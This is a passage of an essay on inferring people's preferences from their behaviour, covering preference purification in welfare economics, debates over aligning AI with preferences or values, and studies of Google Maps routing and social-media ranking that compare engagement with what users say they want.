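Behavioural welfare economists accept that people make mistakes, and use a method called preference purification to try to work out what each person would choose without them. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2022) cites an experiment that shows why they think this is necessary. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose between a chocolate bar and an apple, to be eaten at noon a week later. The workers' choices depended on whether they were asked early or late in the afternoon, which could hardly affect how much they would enjoy the snack.

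In 2001, Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a method that works much like IRL with a biased planner. They designed it for professionals, such as doctors, who decide on behalf of clients. An economist fits prospect theory to the client's hypothetical choices, then uses the fitted model to work out what the client would choose if she maximised expected utility. Suppose an operation gives a patient an even chance of gaining six healthy years or losing four. If she counts losses double, the operation is worth ½ × (6 − 8) = −1 to her, and she refuses it. Without the doubling, it is worth ½ × (6 − 4) = 1, and her doctor recommends it. The method assumes that the doubling is an error and not part of what she cares about.

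Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, object that purification treats a person as if she had a perfectly rational agent inside her and her psychology distorted its decisions. Although no economist believes this literally, purification assumes that she could reason her way to a consistent set of preferences, and its defenders have not described that reasoning. If people choose differently when a shop moves a product to a more prominent shelf, psychologists can explain the change by the extra attention people pay to the product. Calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Sound reasoning might also leave some options unranked, in which case a choice that varies with the shelf needn't involve an error.

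Hausman replied with the case of a man who cares about his health and appearance, occasionally binges on sugar and deeply regrets it. Hausman argued that we can tell this man really prefers fruit to cake without supposing that there is another agent inside him. Infante and colleagues call the man Joe and suppose that he also thinks small pleasures matter and people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In the cafeteria, with cake in front of him, Joe weighs all this up and takes the cake. Later, in front of a mirror, he gives more weight to his waistline and regrets his choice. But if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to take the fruit, he might have regretted that while still in the cafeteria. An economist who calls the cake a mistake has to explain why Joe's judgement at the mirror counts for more than his judgement in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgement reflects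 his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

Joe knew all the relevant facts in both places. Some mistakes are easier to identify, and Sugden accepts in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that correcting them may be unobjectionable. He discusses Bernheim's example of Norma, who chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. Someone has told her what is in them, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, expecting bananas. If she had looked inside, she would have taken the red one.

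Sugden objects to extending this reasoning to an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, in which people valued pairs of investments with identical payouts. One investment might turn $100 into $197 after ten years, while the other earns 7% a year, compounded, on $100 over the same period. If someone values the two differently and doesn't understand compound interest, the researchers treat her valuation of the first as correct. Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct. He also doubts that someone without financial training has a payout in mind that she could get wrong. Researchers could find out by asking her what the second investment will pay. If she adds $7 a year and says $170, she is in the same position as Norma. If she has no figure in mind, Sugden's objection still applies.

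Beck tries to defend purification without assuming an inner agent. He defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met the requirements of "structural" rationality, which concern how attitudes fit together, regardless of the process that produced them. This removes the implausible psychology, but a person can usually become consistent in more than one way. The cake eater could start ordering cake a day ahead or start refusing it at the counter, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer either. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks only options whose order never reverses, so it leaves cake unranked and does not require a choice between the two.

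### Valuing opportunities

Sugden thinks economists should ask what opportunities people have instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. The saver doesn't know whether at 70 she will want a world cruise, help with the cost of care, or money to leave to stray dogs, but she knows that a larger pension is better, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, a canteen that sells both fruit and cake gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit, whichever he picks and however often he changes his mind.

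Sugden addresses his argument to citizens deciding what they want from markets and governments, not to a planner who decides what is good for them. On this view, a government can correct an error only if the people who make it agree that it is one. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they have reason to welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. Sunstein supports fuel-economy rules for cars on similar grounds because, he argues, buyers give too little attention to running costs. Sugden says this argument for the rules fails unless the buyers themselves agree that they do.

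The opportunity criterion doesn't need a reward function, so it avoids most of the difficulties of inferring one. It works less well for people who would be better off with fewer options, like the woman who is happier in a shop that sells only apples. Sugden concedes that someone who expects to give in to temptation might want to restrict her own future choices, and that his scepticism about how often this happens was "perhaps too casual". The criterion also gives little guidance to anyone who has to choose on another person's behalf. For example, a navigation app can show the driver both roads, but it still has to list one first.

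### Letting people correct themselves

Another way to define error is to let people say which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, using six standard principles of rational choice between gambles. For example, transitivity requires that someone who picks A over B and B over C also pick A over C. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C still pick A when C is not on offer.

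For each principle, participants first decided whether to let it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Either decision could affect how much they earned. The researchers also offered the opposite of each principle, such as a rule that picks C over A in the transitivity example, to see whether people would accept any rule an experimenter showed them. About 85% selected the standard principles, and about 10% selected the opposites.

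The participants then chose between gambles of a kind known to produce violations. Wanting to follow a principle made no detectable difference to whether they did. People who had selected a principle violated it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't violated it 24% of the time. Finally, the researchers showed them each conflict between their rules and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither:

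| Response to a conflict | Standard principles (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to follow the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of principles of choice are mistakes by the participants' own standards. This partly answers the complaint that purification has no definition of error. But people changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the independence of irrelevant alternatives and only 29% of conflicts with another principle, which requires choosing a gamble if it gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount. In an online version with 500 people, the researchers tested the principle that adding the same third gamble to both options should leave a choice unchanged. Participants revised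 their choices to follow this principle 31% of the time, and to follow its opposite just as often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data to account for some people and some principles contributing many more conflicts than others. Participants were significantly more likely to bring their choices into line with the standard principle than with its opposite for only two of the six principles, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some of the other four, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence of no effect, because so few people had selected the opposites. Bayle and colleagues then tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants. Of these, 78% selected the principle, but 51% selected its opposite. Those who had broken a rule they selected corrected, on average, 21%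 of their violations of the principle and 7% of their violations of its opposite. Participants therefore did favour the principle when correcting their choices, but they left most violations uncorrected.

It's also unclear how much thought people gave to their revisions. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the principle in 17%. People with above-average scores did the two about equally often. Some participants may have trusted the principle more than their own judgement. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball reduce this risk by showing people where their answers about hypothetical investments conflict, without stating a general principle.

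When a person revises her choices, she shows that she wants them to be consistent, but this doesn't show what is good for her. Someone who chose A from three gambles, but B when only A and B were offered, can become consistent by choosing A both times or B both times. The smoker could satisfy all these principles by smoking every evening. If a researcher showed Joe his two judgements side by side, the one he kept might depend on whether he had eaten.

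### Should machines serve preferences?

Stuart Russell, who posed the problem of IRL for machine learning in 1998, later built a proposal for safe AI on a similar idea. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He doesn't assume that people are rational. Russell points out that when the champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against a Go program, it would have been wrong to infer that he wanted to lose.

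In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) asks what a machine should be aligned with, and distinguishes candidates that include a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A machine that shopped for a smoker would buy cigarettes if it were aligned with her revealed preferences, and nicotine patches if it were aligned with her interests. If it followed moral values, it might also consider the child next door who breathes her smoke.

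Gabriel argues that designers still face moral questions when a machine learns from behaviour. They have to decide whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to leave out people who behave plainly unethically. He concludes that no amount of data on people's existing choices can establish what is right, because people can be mistaken about it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that even a complete record of someone's preferences would leave out much of what she values. People form preferences from reasons, and many of those reasons involve "thick" concepts, such as rudeness or courage, which describe and evaluate at once. From a reward of −4 for taking the last apple, we can predict what the polite dinner guest will do with a fruit bowl. If we know that she declines the apple because taking it would be rude, we can also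 predict that she won't read her phone at the table.

Their other main objection is that some values may have no common scale. Suppose a freelance musician is offered teaching and orchestra work at the same pay, and takes each half the time. Between two teaching jobs that differ by £50, she takes the better-paid one 95% of the time, so under the softmax rule £50 is worth about 3 units of reward. Adding £50 to the teaching job should then make her choose it over the orchestra 95% of the time. If she still takes each about half the time, the two kinds of work may simply not be comparable for her, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. An economist could keep a single scale by supposing that her taste for teaching varies far more from week to week than her taste for money. Her choices alone may not show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for an assistant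 that accepts work for her. If her tastes vary, the assistant should find out how she feels this week, but if the options are incomparable, there may be no answer to find until she makes up her mind.

The best reply on Russell's side is that these critics define preference too narrowly. A person's preferences can include everything she cares about, including politeness and the child next door, and her behaviour is only evidence of them. Her stated reasons are further evidence, so a machine that understands rudeness will be better at inferring her preferences. Having a machine serve her interests or the right values instead also creates a problem, because someone has to decide what those are, and she may disagree with that person.

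This answers much of the objection about thick concepts, but it doesn't help the machine when a person has no settled preference to infer, as may be true of Joe and the musician. The machine also still needs a way to tell a person's preferences from her mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function works for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they suggest aligning the machine with a standard, negotiated by the people affected, for what a good assistant does.

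Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes "thick models of value". These models would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without specifying which values anyone holds. One version represents a value by what a person pays attention to when she chooses. An assistant built this way might infer that a user who asks about her health cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible. *Full-Stack Alignment* also argues that even asking about preferences requires some theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to know that keeping a promise under pressure is a relevant case.

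The paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A fair test would give a thick model and an ordinary reward model the same record of someone's choices and stated reasons, then compare their predictions in unfamiliar situations. Even if the thick model's predictions were clearly better, that would show only that it represents her values better, and her values could still lead her to act against her own good.

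In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and instead rely on preferences. They collected the papers by following citations from four influential works on training AI systems with human feedback, so their sample probably overstates how common this practice is across the field.

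### Adding people together

A machine that serves more than one person must also weigh their preferences against each other. The obvious method is to infer a reward function for each person and add the functions together. Adding them requires a common unit, which people's choices don't supply, as well as several further decisions.

One question is whether to count what people want for others. Suppose a mother and son are planning a holiday. She would enjoy the mountains more than the beach by 3 units, and he would enjoy the beach more by 2. If she cares about his enjoyment as much as her own, and he considers only his own, her choices reveal a preference for the mountains of only 3 − 2 = 1. A machine that adds their inferred rewards gets 1 − 2 = −1 and books the beach. Adding their enjoyment instead gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the mountains were the better choice. The machine has counted the son's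 enjoyment twice, and the mother loses out because she is generous. To avoid this, it would have to separate what she wants for herself from what she wants for him, but her choices show only the total.

People may also change their behaviour once they know how the machine uses it. At the canteen that can serve only one dish, Ben's preference for pasta, at 2 units, outweighed Ann's preference for fish, at 1 unit. If Ann starts taking fish 95% of the time instead of 73%, her inferred preference rises to 3 and the canteen serves fish. She only has to eat fish on a few days when she fancied pasta. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this kind of incentive and the difficulty of the computation among their objections to aggregating preferences.

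Hausman wants welfare economists to advise on how to make the economic pie larger and leave its division to others. Decancq replies that the two can't be separated, because redistribution changes people's behaviour in ways that shrink the pie. He is also more hopeful than Hausman about comparing how well off different people are. One method he recommends is money-metric utility, which measures how well off someone is by the least she would have to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be as satisfied as she is now. It requires only her ranking of the options.

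Suppose Ann and Ben each have 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. Ann ranks bundles by the quantity of rice multiplied by the quantity of beans, so 4 kilos of each would be just as good for her. Ben eats rice and beans only in equal amounts, so 2 kilos of each would be just as good for him. If both foods cost 1 a kilo, these bundles cost 8 for Ann and 4 for Ben, so Ann counts as better off. But if beans cost 16 a kilo, Ann's cheapest equally good bundle is 16 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, which costs 32, while Ben's costs 34. Now Ben counts as better off, although neither their food nor their preferences have changed. Somebody has to choose the reference prices, and then decide whether a gain to the worse-off person should count for more.

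Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people agree on rules for each system than have their preferences added up. The canteen's customers could agree to have fish and pasta on alternate days without anyone measuring how much Ann likes fish. Agreements can be unfair too, though, because a customer who can easily eat somewhere else can hold out for more.

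## What happens when systems act on preferences inferred from behaviour?

Some systems already act on preferences inferred from the behaviour of millions of people. Designers can easily check whether such a system predicts what people do, but they have to ask people whether they like the results, and they usually need an experiment to find out whether people are better off.

### Google Maps

The reported 16 to 24% gain in route quality from using IRL in Google Maps is an improvement in how well recommended routes match the routes travellers took. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) counts a recommendation as correct only if the match is exact. Barnes (2023) calls this measure the "route match rate" in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*.

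For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The average overlap between the recommended route and the route driven rose much less, from 69% to 72%. The researchers had no worldwide data for mopeds and other two-wheelers, but in their test cities the match rate for these vehicles rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

A recommendation can match a traveller's behaviour better without being better for her. The driver who wrongly believes that the bridge often jams might take the river road on nineteen trips out of twenty. An app that always recommended the river road would then match 95% of her trips, while one that always recommended the quicker bridge would match 5%, at least until she started to trust it.

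The trips in the data also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many were presumably following its directions, so their routes partly reflect what Google Maps already recommended. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel, warns that these routes may not reveal the population's preferences.

Most of the gain came from adjustments to particular roads. In the test cities, a reward function based on general features, such as a road's length, surface and speed limit, raised the match rate for driving from 42.7% to 45.5%. Giving every stretch of road its own parameter raised it to 49.3%. Some of these parameters corrected mistakes in the map rather than capturing drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, Google Maps had treated a gated road as private and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Many drivers used the road anyway,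 so IRL gave it a large positive reward. The new recommendation was probably better for drivers, because the gate is almost never closed. In Syracuse, however, the same method favoured a road that does sometimes close.

The researchers accept that some of the rewards they inferred don't reflect users' true preferences. Barnes mentions improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures, and neither account reports whether travellers arrived sooner or were more satisfied. Since then, researchers have applied IRL and related methods to mobile-phone records and travel surveys, mostly to predict where people go and when. Tran and colleagues find little evidence about how well such models predict people's responses to actual changes in a transport system.

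### The smart pantry

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks itself. It never runs out of milk, and it sometimes orders a new food that she turns out to like. But she can't resist Doritos, and she has limited how many she eats by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Since she finishes every bag, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. She ends up eating far more than she wants to.

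The manufacturer wants her to like the pantry enough to buy another, so it has no interest in making her overeat. The fault lies in the design, which treats a prediction of what she will eat as a measure of what she wants. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, because the designer must infer a state of mind from data that record only behaviour. They compare the designer to a submarine commander who knows only how long each sonar pulse takes to return. However many pulses the commander sends, turning those times into distances requires a model of how sound travels through water.

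Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers people's preferences from their behaviour by assuming a model of how they plan. Many systems that rank posts and videos have no such model and simply predict what each person will click on, whether or not the click reflects what the person wants. A program that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses can similarly learn to copy their mistakes. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but the training data don't usually include how long they had been working. The program therefore treats diagnoses made late in a shift as if they were as reliable as the others.

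### When longer visits are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a woman reading posts on a social media platform. With probability p, a post appeals to her impulses and she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise she stops to think about whether to stay. After each post, there is a probability q that she would still, on reflection, like to read another. The posts she wants are worth v each on average, and the time each post takes would be worth W to her if she spent it elsewhere.

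On average, she wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, impulse keeps her reading for another p/(1 − p) posts, and each of these costs her W. The expected value of a visit is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W p/(1 − p)

She knows this about herself, so she opens the app only if the value isn't negative.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five posts, and with no impulsive reading a visit is worth 5. The platform then makes its posts more tempting but no more valuable:

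| Chance that a post appeals to impulse (p) | Posts read after she has had enough | Total posts read | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 if she visited | 0, because she stays away | −4 if she visited |

If a platform measured success by the length of her visits, its results would improve steadily until she suddenly quit. Her visits are longest, at ten posts, when p is 5/6, but at that point they are worth nothing to her.

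The platform can't tell from the length of a visit whether a change has helped her. If it had instead left p at 0 and made the posts interesting enough to raise q to 0.875, she would also read eight posts, but the visit would be worth 8 instead of 2. A change that makes posts more tempting can still help her if it also makes them valuable enough. For example, if raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the average value of a post from 2 to 2.4, the visit would be worth 1.4 × 5 − 1 = 6, up from 5.

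Kleinberg and colleagues assume that her reflective valuation is what she really wants. This normative assumption is harder to defend for someone like Joe, whose careful judgements about the cake contradict each other.

### Asking people what they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

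The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally vary:

| Question about the tweet | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| How angry is the author? | +0.47 |
| Is the author hostile to the other political side? (political tweets) | +0.24 |
| How do you now feel about the other side? (political tweets) | −0.17 |
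| Do you want to see tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (political tweets) | −0.18 |

The ranking satisfied people very slightly better overall but somewhat worse on politics. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than when it showed the most recent tweets first. A designer who looked only at time spent would have missed the dissatisfaction with political tweets.

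Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what people said they wanted, by picking the ten tweets each person rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those Twitter chose. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets that came from the other side or attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those came from Twitter's ranking, so a larger pool might have given a different result.

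*The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook's main feed by Amanda Agan and colleagues. They found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for how interested users were in the content. When asked, however, users valued posts from both groups about equally. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore reduce favouritism by race or religion, though it might increase political favouritism.

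The political result may not hold everywhere. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults arrange their own news feeds, then compared these with a feed designed to maximise engagement. Participants tended to rank low what the engagement feed ranked high, so their feeds agreed with it less than randomly ordered feeds did. They still included a similar amount of content from across the political divide. The comparison does not show that people would be better off with the feeds they arranged.

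Platforms can't ask users about every post. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) instead surveys people about their general values and uses the answers to reorder tweets from their own feeds. This takes far fewer questions, but the designer has to decide how a value such as tolerance applies to a particular tweet.

### Are stated preferences any better?

An engineer who ranks by clicks could reply that when people are asked what they want, their answers describe who they would like to be. Someone may ask for long articles about climate policy and then skip every one. The way a researcher asks can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

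However, if Milli and colleagues' participants had mainly wanted to look good, we would expect them to have rejected attacks on their political opponents. The ranking built from their answers contained about as many of these attacks as Twitter's did, which is some evidence that they were candid about what they wanted. They could still have been wrong about what they would enjoy.

Researchers can test whether clicks come from hasty reactions. *The Inversion Problem* cites a laboratory experiment in which people using a simplified recommender system seemed to show more bias when they had less time to choose. This result helps explain why clicks and stated preferences differ, but it doesn't show which of them a platform should follow.

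People's decisions about whether to use a platform at all could help settle what they value. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user makes this decision on reflection, so her continued visits show that the platform is worth something to her. They don't show how much, because she would keep visiting whether a visit was worth 5 or 1.

Experimenters have also paid or persuaded people to give up social media for a while. *The Inversion Problem* says that these people end up happier. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, citing the same two studies, say more cautiously that people don't appear less happy and that some appear happier. These experiments compare having social media with not having it, but a platform needs to compare two ways of ranking posts.

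A more direct test would randomly assign people, for several months, to a feed ranked by their clicks or one ranked by their answers. Researchers could measure outcomes that neither ranking is designed to improve, such as sleep, mood and time with friends, and ask people which feed they want to keep. If those with the click-based feed did better and wanted to keep it, the engineer's reply would look right. Deciding how much each outcome matters would still require a theory of welfare.

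### Learning from choices that the system has shaped

Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking influences even a feed of the most recent tweets from the accounts someone follows, because people are more likely to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, shows that this influence can last. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023 and included 4,965 active American users, according to a summary by Nature Asia.

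People who switched to X's ranking used the platform more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and began to follow conservative activists. Switching away from it had little effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranking. As *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes, neither switch affected partisanship or hostility between the parties.

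Anyone who inferred these users' tastes from their later activity would find an interest in conservative activists. That interest might be real, and the ranking might have introduced them to something they value, just as the pantry sometimes orders a new food that its owner likes. But the accounts they now follow are not evidence of what they wanted before X ranked their posts.

A post's position also affects the data. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky. Its users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place. Some of this difference may exist because the feed put the best posts first. But if people also "like" a post just because they see it first, a system that ignores position will overestimate their preference for it, and is then more likely to put similar posts first.

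The same thing can happen on the roads. Suppose that a river road and a bridge are equally good, and that drivers with no advice would split evenly between them. An app recommends the river road. Sixty per cent of drivers follow any recommendation, and the rest split evenly, so 80% take the river road. Under the softmax rule with a scale of 1, an observer who ignores the recommendation will infer that the river road is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than the bridge. This inference supports recommending the river road again, and the app's match rate is 80%, although no driver is better off. If the app had started by recommending the bridge, the observer would have inferred an equally strong preference for the bridge. With real traffic, sending most drivers along the river could also slow that road, so the recommendation would change the travel times as well as the data.

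After a year of following the app, some drivers may come to prefer the river road. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak. The inferred preference would then be correct, but the app's recommendations would have partly caused it. To find out how much of the 80% comes from the app, its designers could randomly choose which road to recommend, or give some drivers no recommendation. They could then stop all recommendations. If drivers who had been sent along the river still chose it more often than the others, the recommendations would have left them with a lasting habit or a new taste.
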